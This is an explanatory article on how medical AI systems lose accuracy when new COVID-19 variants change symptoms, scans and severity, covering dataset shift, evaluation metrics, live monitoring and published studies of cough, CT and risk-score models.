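# Medical AI and new disease variants: why accuracy falls and how live monitoring can detect it

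## What does it mean for a medical AI system to fail on a new variant?

A clinical AI system is software trained on the records of past patients to output a diagnosis, a risk score or an alert for use in care. Its accuracy depends on new patients resembling past ones. In infectious disease, new patients may differ because pathogens mutate. A variant is a genetically distinct form of a pathogen, such as the Delta and Omicron forms of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Some variants cause a novel presentation, meaning a pattern of symptoms, images or test results that was absent or rare in the system's training data. The system can then give wrong outputs for the new patients while its overall performance figures look normal.

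In a made-up example, a hospital runs a system that reads chest X-rays and flags viral pneumonia. In one month, 100 patients have an X-ray, and 20 of them have pneumonia. The system flags 18 of the 20 and correctly leaves 72 of the other 80 unflagged, so its accuracy is 90%. The next winter, a variant arrives that leaves fainter shadows on the lungs. In one month, 100 patients again have an X-ray and 20 have pneumonia, but five of the 20 have the new variant. The system flags 14 of the 15 patients with older variants but only two of the five with the new one. By chance, fewer patients that month have heart failure, which had caused false alarms by filling the lungs with fluid, and the system correctly leaves 74 of the other 80 unflagged. Its accuracy is still 90%, even though it missed three of the five patients with the new variant.

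### What the systems take in and put out

Image readers like this one take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph and return a probability for one diagnosis or for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Risk scores use the hospital record. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for seven Toronto hospitals. It takes 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports, and every 24 hours it estimates the chance that the patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Symptom screeners take answers about fever, cough or loss of smell and return a chance of infection. Sound screeners do the same from a recorded cough or breath, and the review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* covers one type.

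Language models take text, such as a clinician's question or a set of notes, and return text. They have no fixed list of answers and often no probability to check, so the measures below are harder to apply to them. They also have a risk of their own, which *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls knowledge staleness. Without updates, a model can keep applying old diagnostic criteria or miss an emerging disease.

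### Measuring a failure

To check any of these outputs, someone needs the label, which is the correct answer for the case (ground truth is another name for it). A reference test supplies the label: a laboratory test on a swab, say, or the judgement of an expert panel. The hospital also needs a decision threshold, the probability above which the system flags a patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that medical reasons should set it. A threshold of 10%, for instance, amounts to accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. With labels and a threshold in hand, the second month of the made-up case looks like this:

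| | Pneumonia, older variants (15) | Pneumonia, new variant (5) | No pneumonia (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 3 | 74 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Here it is 16 of 20, or 80%, down from 90% the winter before. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Here it is 74 of 80, or 92.5%, up from 90%. These changes cancel out, so overall accuracy is still 90%. Sensitivity is 93% for the older variants and 40% for the new one, but the 40% is very uncertain because it comes from only five patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%.

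Sensitivity and specificity both move with the threshold. The AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. Take every possible pair of one patient with the disease and one without, which makes 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs here, and count the share in which the diseased patient has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because this is an average over diseased patients, a rare variant barely shifts it. If w is the share of diseased patients who have the new variant, then

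AUC = (1 − w) × AUC(older variants) + w × AUC(new variant).

Suppose the system has an AUC of 0.95 on older variants and 0.55, little better than chance, on the new one. When the new variant accounts for 5% of cases, the overall AUC is 0.93. It falls to 0.75 only when the new variant accounts for half of them. Overall sensitivity is also an average weighted by each group's share of cases.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a system is calibrated at 10%, then 10% of the patients to whom it gives that risk have the disease. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged,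 but the estimates would then be too low to justify the more extensive operation, even for a woman at extremely high risk. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, appraisals of machine-learning prediction models across medicine have repeatedly found that calibration is the measure studies most often omit.

### Four ways the data can change

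The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs x and correct answer y occurs. Dataset shift is any difference in this distribution between the training data and the data the system now receives. The distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the chance of disease given the inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. Real cases seldom fit the definition so neatly. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) is a review by an expert group convened by the MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator. It classifies as covariate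 shift a software update to mammography machines, after which an unchanged AI system recalled three times as many women. This example fits only loosely, because the same breast now produced different pixel values, so the chance of disease given a particular pixel pattern had probably changed as well.

When only the frequency of a disease changes, p(y) changes but p(x|y), the way each disease looks, does not. Researchers call this label shift, prevalence shift or target drift. An outbreak of a familiar infection is the standard example. Sensitivity is calculated only from diseased patients and specificity only from the others, so neither depends on prevalence. The AUC also stays the same, but the model's calibration fails. Guan and colleagues imagine a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, used in another where 20% do. If nothing else differs, every patient's odds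 of sepsis in the second hospital are 2.25 times what they would be in the first, and a patient whose risk the model puts at 20% has a true risk of 36%.

This pattern applies to diagnosis, where the disease causes the inputs. In prognosis, present characteristics lead to a later outcome. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that a change in the mix of patients then has the opposite effect, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUC changes. The mathematics is solid, but there is little empirical evidence for diagnostic models, which were the subject of only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models that van Amsterdam could use.

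Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), which means the same inputs now go with different correct answers. Revised diagnostic criteria can cause it overnight. So can a variant that leaves different marks in the body, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) calls manifestation shift. As an invented example, suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, and the X-ray looks clear in 90% of patients without it and 5% of those with it. A patient with a clear X-ray then has a 1 in 73 chance of pneumonia. If every case now comes from a new variant that leaves 40% of its patients with a clear X-ray, the chance rises to 1 in 10 for the same image. Castro and colleagues warn that manifestation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed.

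The remaining form is a disease that is not among the system's possible answers. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) opens with this case, using the example of a diagnostic system when COVID-19 arrives. The system knows k diseases. A new one, y = k + 1, had zero probability in training but now occurs, while the known diseases look the same as before. A system that can only choose among the k known diseases is wrong about every patient with the new one, however confident its answer. Unlabelled patient data can reveal how common the new disease is, but Garg and colleagues prove that this requires a range of inputs that the new disease never produces and in which the known diseases can still be told apart. In dermatology, the 2026 review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration,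 where the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average share it got right across diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly hard, though the two datasets also differed in other ways.

Whether a new variant counts as concept shift or as a new disease depends on what the system is asked. If it is asked whether a patient has pneumonia, the correct answer is still "pneumonia", but the disease looks different. If it is asked which pathogen is responsible, the variant may not be among the answers it can give. Papers also differ in how they classify the same events. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats the arrival of a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift. The classification matters because it determines the remedy. Simple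 recalibration of the outputs can correct for a change in disease frequency, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that this relies on no other shift being present, and that a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in frequency.

### Three claims that need different evidence

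Someone who says "the system is failing on the new variant" is making three claims: that the data changed, that the accuracy changed, and that the variant is the cause.

A model's inputs and outputs are enough to show that the data changed, but not whether the change caused harm. Rotalinti and colleagues note that after covariate drift, a model may still rank patients correctly even though more or fewer of them score above the treatment threshold. Accuracy can also drop with little visible change in the inputs, as in the clear X-ray example.

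Detecting a change in accuracy requires labels, and locating it requires labels for patients in the affected groups. A concentration of errors is called failure correlation, a statistical association between a system's errors and a feature of the patient, the pathogen or the setting. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal basis for it. The paper gives every case a marker Z, equal to 1 if the output was correct and 0 if not, and tests whether the joint distribution of Z and the patient's features differs before and after deployment. In the made-up hospital, the overall error rate was 10% in both months, so a test on the average detects no change. But among patients with pneumonia, the system missed three of five with the new variant and one of 15 with older ones. The joint test also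 responds when only the mix of patients changes and the error rate within each group stays the same, so a positive result still requires checking each group separately.

A correlation between a new variant and missed cases doesn't show that the variant caused the misses. Suppose all five patients with the new variant had their X-rays on the portable machine in the isolation ward. The machine might then explain the misses, which researchers could check by comparing patients with and without the variant on that machine in the same weeks. Causes are harder to separate in real data. Rotalinti and colleagues observe that COVID-19 vaccination could change both how common the disease was and how often it led to death, and they call dividing a performance loss among its causes an open challenge. The software's answers can also change when the cases stay the same. Guan and colleagues cite a study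 in which GPT-4, a 2023 language model long since superseded, chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them months later, though some of the difference may have been the ordinary randomness of such models.

### The path of a live monitor

A live monitor is a process that checks the system during daily use. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* compares it to the MOT, the periodic roadworthiness test for British cars. Such monitoring is far from routine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

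The monitor starts with a log of every input and output, ideally with the date, the machine and the software version. It then compares recent cases with a baseline from a period when the system worked well. Guan and colleagues write the rule as δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε, which means that the monitor raises an alarm when the distance δ between the baseline distribution P_ref and the current distribution P_cur exceeds a limit ε. This is called label-free monitoring because it doesn't use the correct answers. Subasri and colleagues ran such a comparison on their Toronto data with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. They detected no shift when they took the pandemic period as a whole, but the moving window showed one in April 2020. The first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown coincided with that shift, so the alarm could be used to date the change but not to tell which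 of the two caused it.

The labels arrive after the alarm. For the Toronto score, they arrive within two weeks because the outcome is death or survival over that period. For an infection, someone has to order a reference test, and the choice of whom to test can distort the result. If doctors test mainly the patients the system flagged, missed cases go uncounted and sensitivity looks better than it is, a problem called verification bias. With usable labels, the monitor can compare performance directly, and it raises a second kind of alarm when current performance falls below the baseline by more than a set margin.

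The next step is to investigate, and published schemes start in different places. Dolin and colleagues test for a change in the data, then for a loss of performance, then for the affected subgroup. Rotalinti and colleagues start from the loss of performance and look for its cause in the patient population, measurement quality and labelling. The difference matters for variants because a hospital that collects labels only after an alarm about its inputs will miss a variant whose X-rays look ordinary. The only protection is to keep labelling a small random sample of patients even when nothing seems wrong.

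## Why can a system that worked before go wrong on a new variant or presentation?

The patterns a clinical AI system learned from past patients can stop holding when a new variant causes different symptoms, looks different on scans or changes how often the illness becomes severe. Changes in vaccination, treatment or scanner settings during the same months can have the same effect.

For a diagnostic system, the damage depends on how well it detects the new variant and on how common that variant is:

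overall sensitivity = Σ_v (share of variant v among the infected) × (sensitivity for variant v),

where Σ_v means adding up over all variants in circulation. Suppose a system detects 90% of infections with an old variant and 40% of those with a new one. Its overall sensitivity is 85% when the new variant causes a tenth of infections and 45% when it causes nine tenths. The change can take only weeks. Nyberg, Ferguson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of the risks of hospitalisation and death*, date England's first reported Omicron case to 27 November 2021. By the week of 10 January, Omicron made up more than 99% of the cases that laboratories sequenced.

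### Changed symptoms

The simplest case is a screening rule that uses one symptom, such as a hypothetical rule that classes anyone who has lost their sense of smell as infected. In this example, 100 of 1,000 people have the infection. Loss of smell occurs in 50% of people infected with the old variant, 17% of people infected with the new one and 5% of uninfected people.

| | Old variant | New variant |
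|---|---|---|
| Infected, flagged | 50 | 17 |
| Infected, missed | 50 | 83 |
| Not infected, flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Not infected, not flagged | 855 | 855 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 53% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.5% | 87.2% |

The rule used to miss 50% of infections and now misses 83%. It produces as many false alarms as before, but they now outnumber the correct alarms. Overall accuracy falls by only about three points because the rule still correctly classifies the 855 uninfected people without the symptom, who make up most of the total. Classifying everyone as uninfected would now be more accurate, at 90%.

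The smell figures are close to real ones. *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission* (Menni, Valdes and colleagues, 2022) used data from a British app in which people logged their symptoms and test results. It compared 4,990 people who tested positive while Delta was dominant with 4,990 who tested positive while Omicron was dominant, matched by age, sex and number of vaccine doses. Loss of smell fell from 52.7% to 16.7%, while sore throat rose from 60.8% to 70.5%. All the participants had symptoms and at least two vaccine doses, so the percentages may not hold for other people. The researchers inferred the variant from the date, and up to 30% of cases in each period could have been other variants. This probably made the difference look smaller than it was.

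An infection screener also has to tell infected people from uninfected ones, which requires data on both. *Variant-specific symptoms of COVID-19* (Whitaker, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) uses such data from REACT-1, a survey that sent swabs to random samples of the population between May 2020 and March 2022. Participants reported their symptoms before they knew their result. Of the roughly 1.5 million adults tested, 17,448 were positive. For each symptom, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive swab among people with the symptom divided by the odds among people without it. In the invented example, this ratio falls from 19 to about 4.

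In the survey, the odds ratio for loss or change of smell was 50 for the original strain, 38 for Alpha and 73 for Delta. It dropped to 13 for BA.1 and 17 for BA.2, the first two forms of Omicron to dominate in England. Fever became the strongest sign, with odds ratios of 18 for BA.1 and 30 for BA.2. Whitaker and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to find the set of symptoms that best predicted infection with each variant. The set included loss of taste, a new persistent cough and fever for every variant, but runny nose, sore throat, sneezing and hoarse voice only for Omicron. A screener fitted to Delta cases would therefore have given too much weight to smell and too little to cold symptoms for Omicron.

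Smell was still a useful signal, however, with an odds ratio of 13. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) state that a symptom cannot be used to detect a disease if a shift affects how the disease produces it. Taken literally, this is too strong, and they later acknowledge that unstable relationships can retain some predictive value. The system needs a new weight for the symptom, and finding it requires labelled cases of the new variant.

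It is less clear why the symptoms changed. Immunity from vaccines and earlier infections grew over the same 22 months, and Whitaker and colleagues say this makes the effect of the mutations hard to isolate. They adjusted for vaccination, but that does not remove every difference in immunity. The cause does not affect how many patients a screener misses in England that winter, but it matters when a hospital elsewhere wants to use the English results, because its patients may have the same variant and a different history of infection and vaccination.

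### Changed lung images

Image readers face the same problem. *Comparative Analysis of Clinical and CT Findings in Patients with SARS-CoV-2* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared CT scans from 503 patients at one hospital in Wuhan. Two radiologists sorted the abnormal scans using criteria the Radiological Society of North America had published during the first wave. Under these criteria, a "typical" scan shows the pattern radiologists already associated with COVID-19 by then, such as hazy patches (ground-glass opacities) in the outer parts of both lungs.

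| | Original strain (245 patients) | Delta (90) | Omicron (168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 96% | 81% | 44% |
| Typical, among abnormal scans | 97% | 75% | 66% |
| Typical, among all patients | 93% | 61% | 29% |

The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, gives a rough idea of how an image reader trained in early 2020 would perform. (One passage in the paper gives 67% abnormal scans for Delta, but 81% matches the abstract and the breakdown by appearance.) If the reader recognised the typical pattern perfectly and flagged nothing else, its sensitivity among these patients would fall from 93% to 29%. More than half of the Omicron patients had no visible abnormality, so retraining on CT scans would not help detect pneumonia in them. Retraining might help with the others, because their scans had features that were rare at first. For example, nodules or masses appeared in 3% of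 abnormal scans with the original strain and 23% with Omicron.

The groups also differed in age and vaccination. The patients with the original strain were 58 years old on average and had no vaccine available, whereas the Omicron patients averaged 45 and 88% of them had received at least one dose. Within the Omicron group, 36% of patients with a third dose had an abnormal scan, compared with 57% of those without one, so immunity probably accounts for part of the fall.

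*Survey on chest CT findings in COVID-19 patients in Okinawa, Japan* (Tsuchiya, Yonamine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar change across 11 hospitals. The share of scans typical of COVID-19 fell from 65% in the Delta wave to 16% in the Omicron wave, while the share with no sign of pneumonia rose from 14% to 50%. Scans that looked like some other infection rose from 2% to 14%, and an image reader could mistake these for a different disease. Three of the hospitals changed their rules for whom to scan between the waves, but none widened them. Scanning fewer mild cases should have raised the share with pneumonia, so the rule changes are unlikely to explain the fall in typical scans.

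### Changed patients without the infection

A diagnostic system also learns what uninfected patients look like, and their symptoms can change even if the virus does not mutate. In the REACT-1 survey, the share of all respondents with at least one of 26 symptoms rose from 13.5% while the original strain dominated to 21.9% in January to March 2022. COVID-19 caused some of this increase, because 4.4% of respondents tested positive in the later period and most of them had symptoms. Among uninfected respondents, the share with symptoms still rose from about 13% to roughly 19.5%. Winter colds and the return of social contact are plausible reasons, though the survey did not test for other infections.

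Although BA.2 undermined a loss-of-smell rule, it would have made a crude screener that flags anyone with any of the 26 symptoms more sensitive. The screener's sensitivity would have risen from 45% for the original strain to 76% for BA.2, because a larger share of infected people had symptoms. Its false alarms among uninfected people would also have risen, by about half between the two periods.

Changes among uninfected people can be enough to make a system less accurate. Suppose that in the invented example the old variant never goes away, but another virus raises the share of uninfected people with loss of smell from 5% to 10%. The rule still finds 50 of the 100 infected people, but false alarms double to 90, so only 36% of positive results are correct. A hospital that tracked only the sensitivity for each variant would miss this problem.

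### Changed severity

A risk score predicts what will happen to a patient, so it can fail even when patients come in with the same symptoms and test results as before. If x stands for the patient's recorded characteristics, y for the outcome and v for the variant, then

p(y|x) = Σ_v p(v|x) × p(y|x, v).

The first factor, p(v|x), is the chance that a patient with these characteristics has variant v. The second, p(y|x, v), is the risk for such a patient with that variant. Suppose patients with a certain record have a 10% risk of hospital admission with Delta and 4% with Omicron. Once Omicron accounts for 80% of them, their average risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. A score built during the Delta wave still gives 10%, because its inputs have not changed.

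A gap of that size is realistic. Nyberg and colleagues compared 448,843 Delta cases with just over a million Omicron cases in England during six weeks when both variants were circulating. They compared people who tested positive on the same date, which largely rules out changes in treatment as an explanation, and accounted for age, region, vaccination and known past infection. The hazard ratio for Omicron compared with Delta was 0.41 for hospital admission and 0.31 for death. For uncommon outcomes, a hazard ratio is close to a ratio of risks.

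The reduction differed by age, which complicates any repair. For hospital admission, the hazard ratio was 0.25 among people in their sixties and 0.47 among those aged 80 or over. Among children under ten it was 1.10, with a confidence interval that included 1. If a young child and a 65-year-old had the same predicted risk under Delta, that prediction would still be about right for the child but about four times the actual risk for the adult. Dividing every prediction by the same number cannot fix both. The ranking of patients by risk also changes, which can lower the AUC as well as worsen calibration.

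Vaccination changes p(y|x, v) if the score doesn't record it. The hazard ratio for hospital admission with Omicron compared with Delta was 0.30 among unvaccinated people and 0.41 among everyone. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that Omicron was intrinsically much milder than Delta, but that vaccines protected less well against it, which offset part of that reduction in severity. *Severity of the Omicron SARS‐CoV‐2 variant compared with the previous lineages*, a systematic review, also found lower admission rates with Omicron in every study, whatever the patients' vaccination status.

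QCOVID, an English model that predicts the risk of death or hospital admission from COVID-19, was updated as the pandemic changed. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults* (Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth version, built from data on 1.3 million adults who tested positive in the Omicron wave. This version accounts for previous infection and the number of vaccine doses. Men with four or more doses had a 92% lower risk of death than otherwise similar unvaccinated men. The first two versions were built from unvaccinated populations and had no field for vaccination, so they would give a man with four doses the same risk as an otherwise similar unvaccinated man, although the true risks differ more than tenfold.

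Changes in treatment can also make old predictions too high. In *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality*, Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues (2026) followed 7,973 patients at seven Colombian hospitals between March 2020 and September 2021, before Omicron emerged. After corticosteroids came into routine use in July 2020, the 4C Mortality Score, which estimates a COVID-19 patient's risk of death, overestimated deaths, especially among high-risk patients, but its ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed.

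But the same change in treatment did not have the same effect everywhere. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* covers 76,588 British patients from the second wave, when steroids were routine, and reports ranking and calibration similar to those of the first wave. This may be partly because the score was developed on British patients, whereas the Colombian hospitals differed from its original setting in many ways. Other changes in Britain may also have offset the benefit of steroids.

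Whether a model accounts for changes over time can also affect its accuracy. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time* compares two models from the first wave. The New York model greatly overestimated deaths in the second wave in both New York and the Netherlands, and the paper suggests that improving care was part of the reason. The Dutch model did reasonably well in both places, though it somewhat overestimated deaths in New York. Its developers had adjusted its predictions to match the risks at the end of the first wave, in August 2020, when doctors had learned a good deal about treatment.

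A model's predictions can also shift while the death rate stays about the same. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* reports an observed death rate of about 20% in each of three waves among 1,618 patients in Barcelona. The model's average prediction rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 1.11 to 0.83. Patients in the later waves looked sicker on the model's inputs but did not die more often. The differences in AUC between waves could be due to chance. These results don't show how much of the fall in the ratio came from treatment, the variant, or a change in who came to hospital.

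The meaning of an image finding may also depend on the variant. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Risks of Unfavorable Corticosteroid Response in Patients with Mild-to-Moderate COVID-19*, ran a commercial X-ray reader on images from 258 patients in South Korea who were taking steroids. A poor response to the drugs was linked to a high score for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or cells) while Delta dominated, and to a high score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) while Omicron dominated. This would be a case of p(y|x, v) differing between variants, but the evidence is weak because only 52 patients in the whole study responded poorly, and a link that appears in one small group and not in another may be due to chance.

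### A disease with no matching output

The software in the Korean study can report eight findings, including consolidation, collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, but COVID-19 is not one of them. A doctor can still use it because "consolidation" correctly describes many lungs with COVID-19, and someone else can work out the cause. A system that names diseases can't report an abnormality without also naming a cause.

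Such a system can also be wrong with high confidence. Suppose it chooses between bacterial pneumonia and heart failure, which are equally common, and receives an X-ray of a kind that occurs in 1 in 1,000 patients with bacterial pneumonia and 1 in 10,000 with heart failure. The image is unusual for both diseases, but the system's probabilities have to add up to 100%, so it reports bacterial pneumonia with 91% confidence. The patient may have a third disease that routinely produces such images, but the 91% only compares bacterial pneumonia with heart failure.

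Hospital records can also lack the correct diagnosis. Butler and colleagues note that ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, had no code for COVID-19 until April 2020. Until then, hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A system trained on those records learns to label the new disease as an old one, and anyone checking its answers against the recorded codes would count them as correct.

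A language model's knowledge starts to go out of date at its training cut-off, the date after which its training data contain no new text. Guan and colleagues call this knowledge staleness. If an outbreak starts later, nothing in the training text connects its symptoms with the new disease. A model whose text ended in 2019 could reasonably have called a case of COVID-19 a viral pneumonia, but its training text contained nothing about the new virus, how it spread or which test to order. A cut-off during an outbreak causes a subtler error. If a model was trained on text up to the autumn of 2021, that text would have included a great deal about loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19 and nothing about Omicron.

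This argument is based on how such models work, not on a measured failure in an outbreak, but there are close parallels in ordinary medicine. Butler and colleagues warn of models that become "time-locked" to outdated clinical standards. They give the example of sepsis, whose definition changed in 2016 from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. Connecting a language model to current guidance can help if someone has already written that guidance and the model finds and follows it. Such guidance may not exist in the first weeks of an outbreak.

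### Shortcuts that stop working

A system can fail when a variant arrives even if the variant looks exactly like earlier ones. This happens through shortcut learning, which is relying on an incidental feature that appeared alongside the disease in the training data. Butler and colleagues describe it in systems that look for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Dermatologists often draw on the skin next to a suspicious mole, so markings appear more often beside cancers. A system can learn to use the markings and then do badly in a clinic where doctors mark fewer moles or different ones, even though the cancers are the same.

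Hospital practices often change around the time a new variant arrives, and the Wuhan scans contain a possible example. Of the 245 scans from patients with the original strain, 105 had slices 5 mm thick, while every Delta and Omicron scan had slices of 1.25 mm. If a developer had trained a COVID-19 detector on the original-strain scans, using comparison scans of uninfected people from a machine set to thin slices, the system could have learned to treat thick slices as a sign of COVID-19. It would then have missed more cases once the hospital used thin slices for everyone, and Delta would have seemed to be the cause because it appeared at about the same time.

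As with the portable X-ray machine in the made-up hospital, researchers could test whether the new variant or the slice thickness caused the errors by comparing patients with and without the variant whose scans have the same slice thickness. They can also edit the images. Butler and colleagues discuss methods that paint over the skin markings in a photograph to check whether the system's answer changes when the mole stays the same. The right repair depends on the cause, because collecting more cases of the new variant is a slow way to fix a problem with slice thickness.

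### When a new variant should do no harm

The formulas also show when a new variant does not reduce accuracy. If a diagnostic system has the same sensitivity for every variant, its overall sensitivity does not depend on the variants' shares, because they always add up to one. This happens when the features the system uses are equally common with each variant. Its specificity also has to stay the same, so those features must be as common among uninfected patients as before. A risk score remains reliable if patients with the same recorded characteristics face the same risk whichever variant they have.

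Alpha changed the symptoms of COVID-19 only slightly. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* used reports submitted to a UK symptom app in the last months of 2020, as Alpha spread. It found no association between Alpha's share of infections and the type or number of symptoms. But Whitaker and colleagues found that 55% of people infected with Alpha reported symptoms, compared with 45% for the original strain. The two results are compatible because most app users took a test only when they felt ill, so the app recorded few infections without symptoms. A screener for people who already felt ill would probably have worked as well on Alpha as before, and one for the general population might have found slightly more cases.

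How much a new variant reduces accuracy depends on the system as well as on the virus. In *Dominant CT Patterns and Immune Responses during the Early Infection Phases*, ground-glass patterns were about as common with Omicron as with earlier variants, but organising pneumonia patterns, in which scar-like tissue fills the small airways, fell from 20% of patients to 2%. An image reader that relied on ground-glass patterns might have stayed almost as accurate, while one that relied on organising pneumonia would have lost most of its signal. Developers often do not know which features their system uses, so they cannot tell from a clinical description of the variant alone whether the system will stay accurate.

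## How much accuracy have systems for diagnosing infection lost as pathogens changed?

Several groups have tested diagnostic systems on patients as new COVID-19 variants spread, and their results range from no measurable loss of accuracy to an AUC barely above chance. Most of the systems were small models built for a single task. The studies did not measure how much accuracy language models lost, or how much any system lost on drug-resistant bacteria, measles, mpox or influenza. Almost all the studies compared different periods, and much besides the virus changed between those periods.

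### Cough recordings

In *Limitations of the Cough Sound-Based COVID-19 Diagnosis Artificial Intelligence Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) report one of the steepest falls in accuracy. They trained a model on coughs that volunteers had recorded with a University of Cambridge app between April 2020 and April 2021, holding back a fifth of the recordings for testing. They then ran the model on two other collections of volunteers' recordings, Virufy and Coswara.

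| Recordings | Variant circulating | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, held back for testing | Original strain, then Alpha | 0.93 |
| Virufy | Mainly the original strain | 0.92 |
| Coswara, first period | Alpha | 0.83 |
| Coswara, second period | Delta | 0.77 |
| Coswara, third period | Omicron | 0.55 |

The AUC falls by 0.38 from top to bottom, but 0.10 of that drop occurs between the Cambridge recordings and the first Coswara period. Alpha circulated during both, so different phones, instructions or volunteers are more likely causes than a change of variant. The other 0.28 occurs within Coswara, where only the period changes.

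The mix of people in Coswara also changed, however. Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection*, put its usable cough recordings in date order. Infected people made 165 of the first 1,395 recordings (12%) and 482 of the last 601 (80%). Prevalence alone does not affect the AUC, but a jump like this suggests that different kinds of people were volunteering by the end. For example, if the uninfected volunteers of 2022 mostly had colds, they would have been harder to tell from infected people than the healthy volunteers of 2020.

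The jump also leaves few uninfected people in the later recordings, and Kim and colleagues report their AUCs without confidence intervals. If, for example, each Coswara period contained 100 infected and 50 uninfected people, the fall from 0.83 to 0.77 could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 0.77 to 0.55 could not. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a loss in the Omicron period than for a steady decline from one variant to the next.

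Ganitidis and colleagues also found a loss of accuracy. For each of two collections of coughs, Coswara and the Cambridge app, they trained a model on the older 70% of recordings and tested it on the newer 30%. On test recordings from the older period, the AUC was 0.67 for Coswara and 0.69 for the Cambridge app, and both models did worse on the newer recordings. They split the recordings by date, not by variant, so the decline can't be attributed to any one variant.

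The two studies also report different starting accuracy for cough models on recordings from the same app, with an AUC of 0.93 for Kim and colleagues and 0.69 for Ganitidis and colleagues. Ganitidis and colleagues used only English-speaking participants and kept each person's recordings on one side of the split, so that a model could not score well by recognising a voice or a phone. Kim and colleagues' AUC of 0.92 on Virufy suggests that their model had learned something that carried over to other recordings. However, if their starting figure was too high, the loss measured from it is also overstated.

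### A commercial test that failed its confirmation study

The Australian company ResApp Health met a similar problem when it tried to sell a cough test. Its March 2022 press release, *Detecting COVID-19 using only a smartphone*, announced a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80% in 741 patients from the United States and India, 446 of them infected. These figures came from K-fold cross-validation, which divides the patients into K groups and tests the algorithm on each group after training it on the others. Each round uses test patients who were left out of the training, but they come from the same clinics and months as the training patients. If infected and uninfected patients differed in some irrelevant way, such as the room where staff recorded them, the algorithm could use that difference to tell them apart in every round.

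Three months later, ResApp had results from a confirmation study. Pfizer was buying the company and had agreed to pay 20.7 cents a share instead of 14.6 if the test reached a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 71%. According to Biotech Daily's *Resapp Fails Confirmation Target* (2022), the test reached a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 58%, and an independent statistician verified the figures.

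Omicron could explain the lower accuracy, although the company had compared variants in the pilot. Ang reported in *Smartphone-based COVID-19 detection test from Australia shows high accuracy* that ResApp described the pilot's performance as "consistent" between the Delta and Omicron periods. But if the cross-validation mixed patients from both periods, the algorithm had already trained on coughs from the Omicron period before it was tested on Omicron patients. The result would then show that one algorithm can learn both variants, but would be little evidence of how well it handles a variant missing from its training data.

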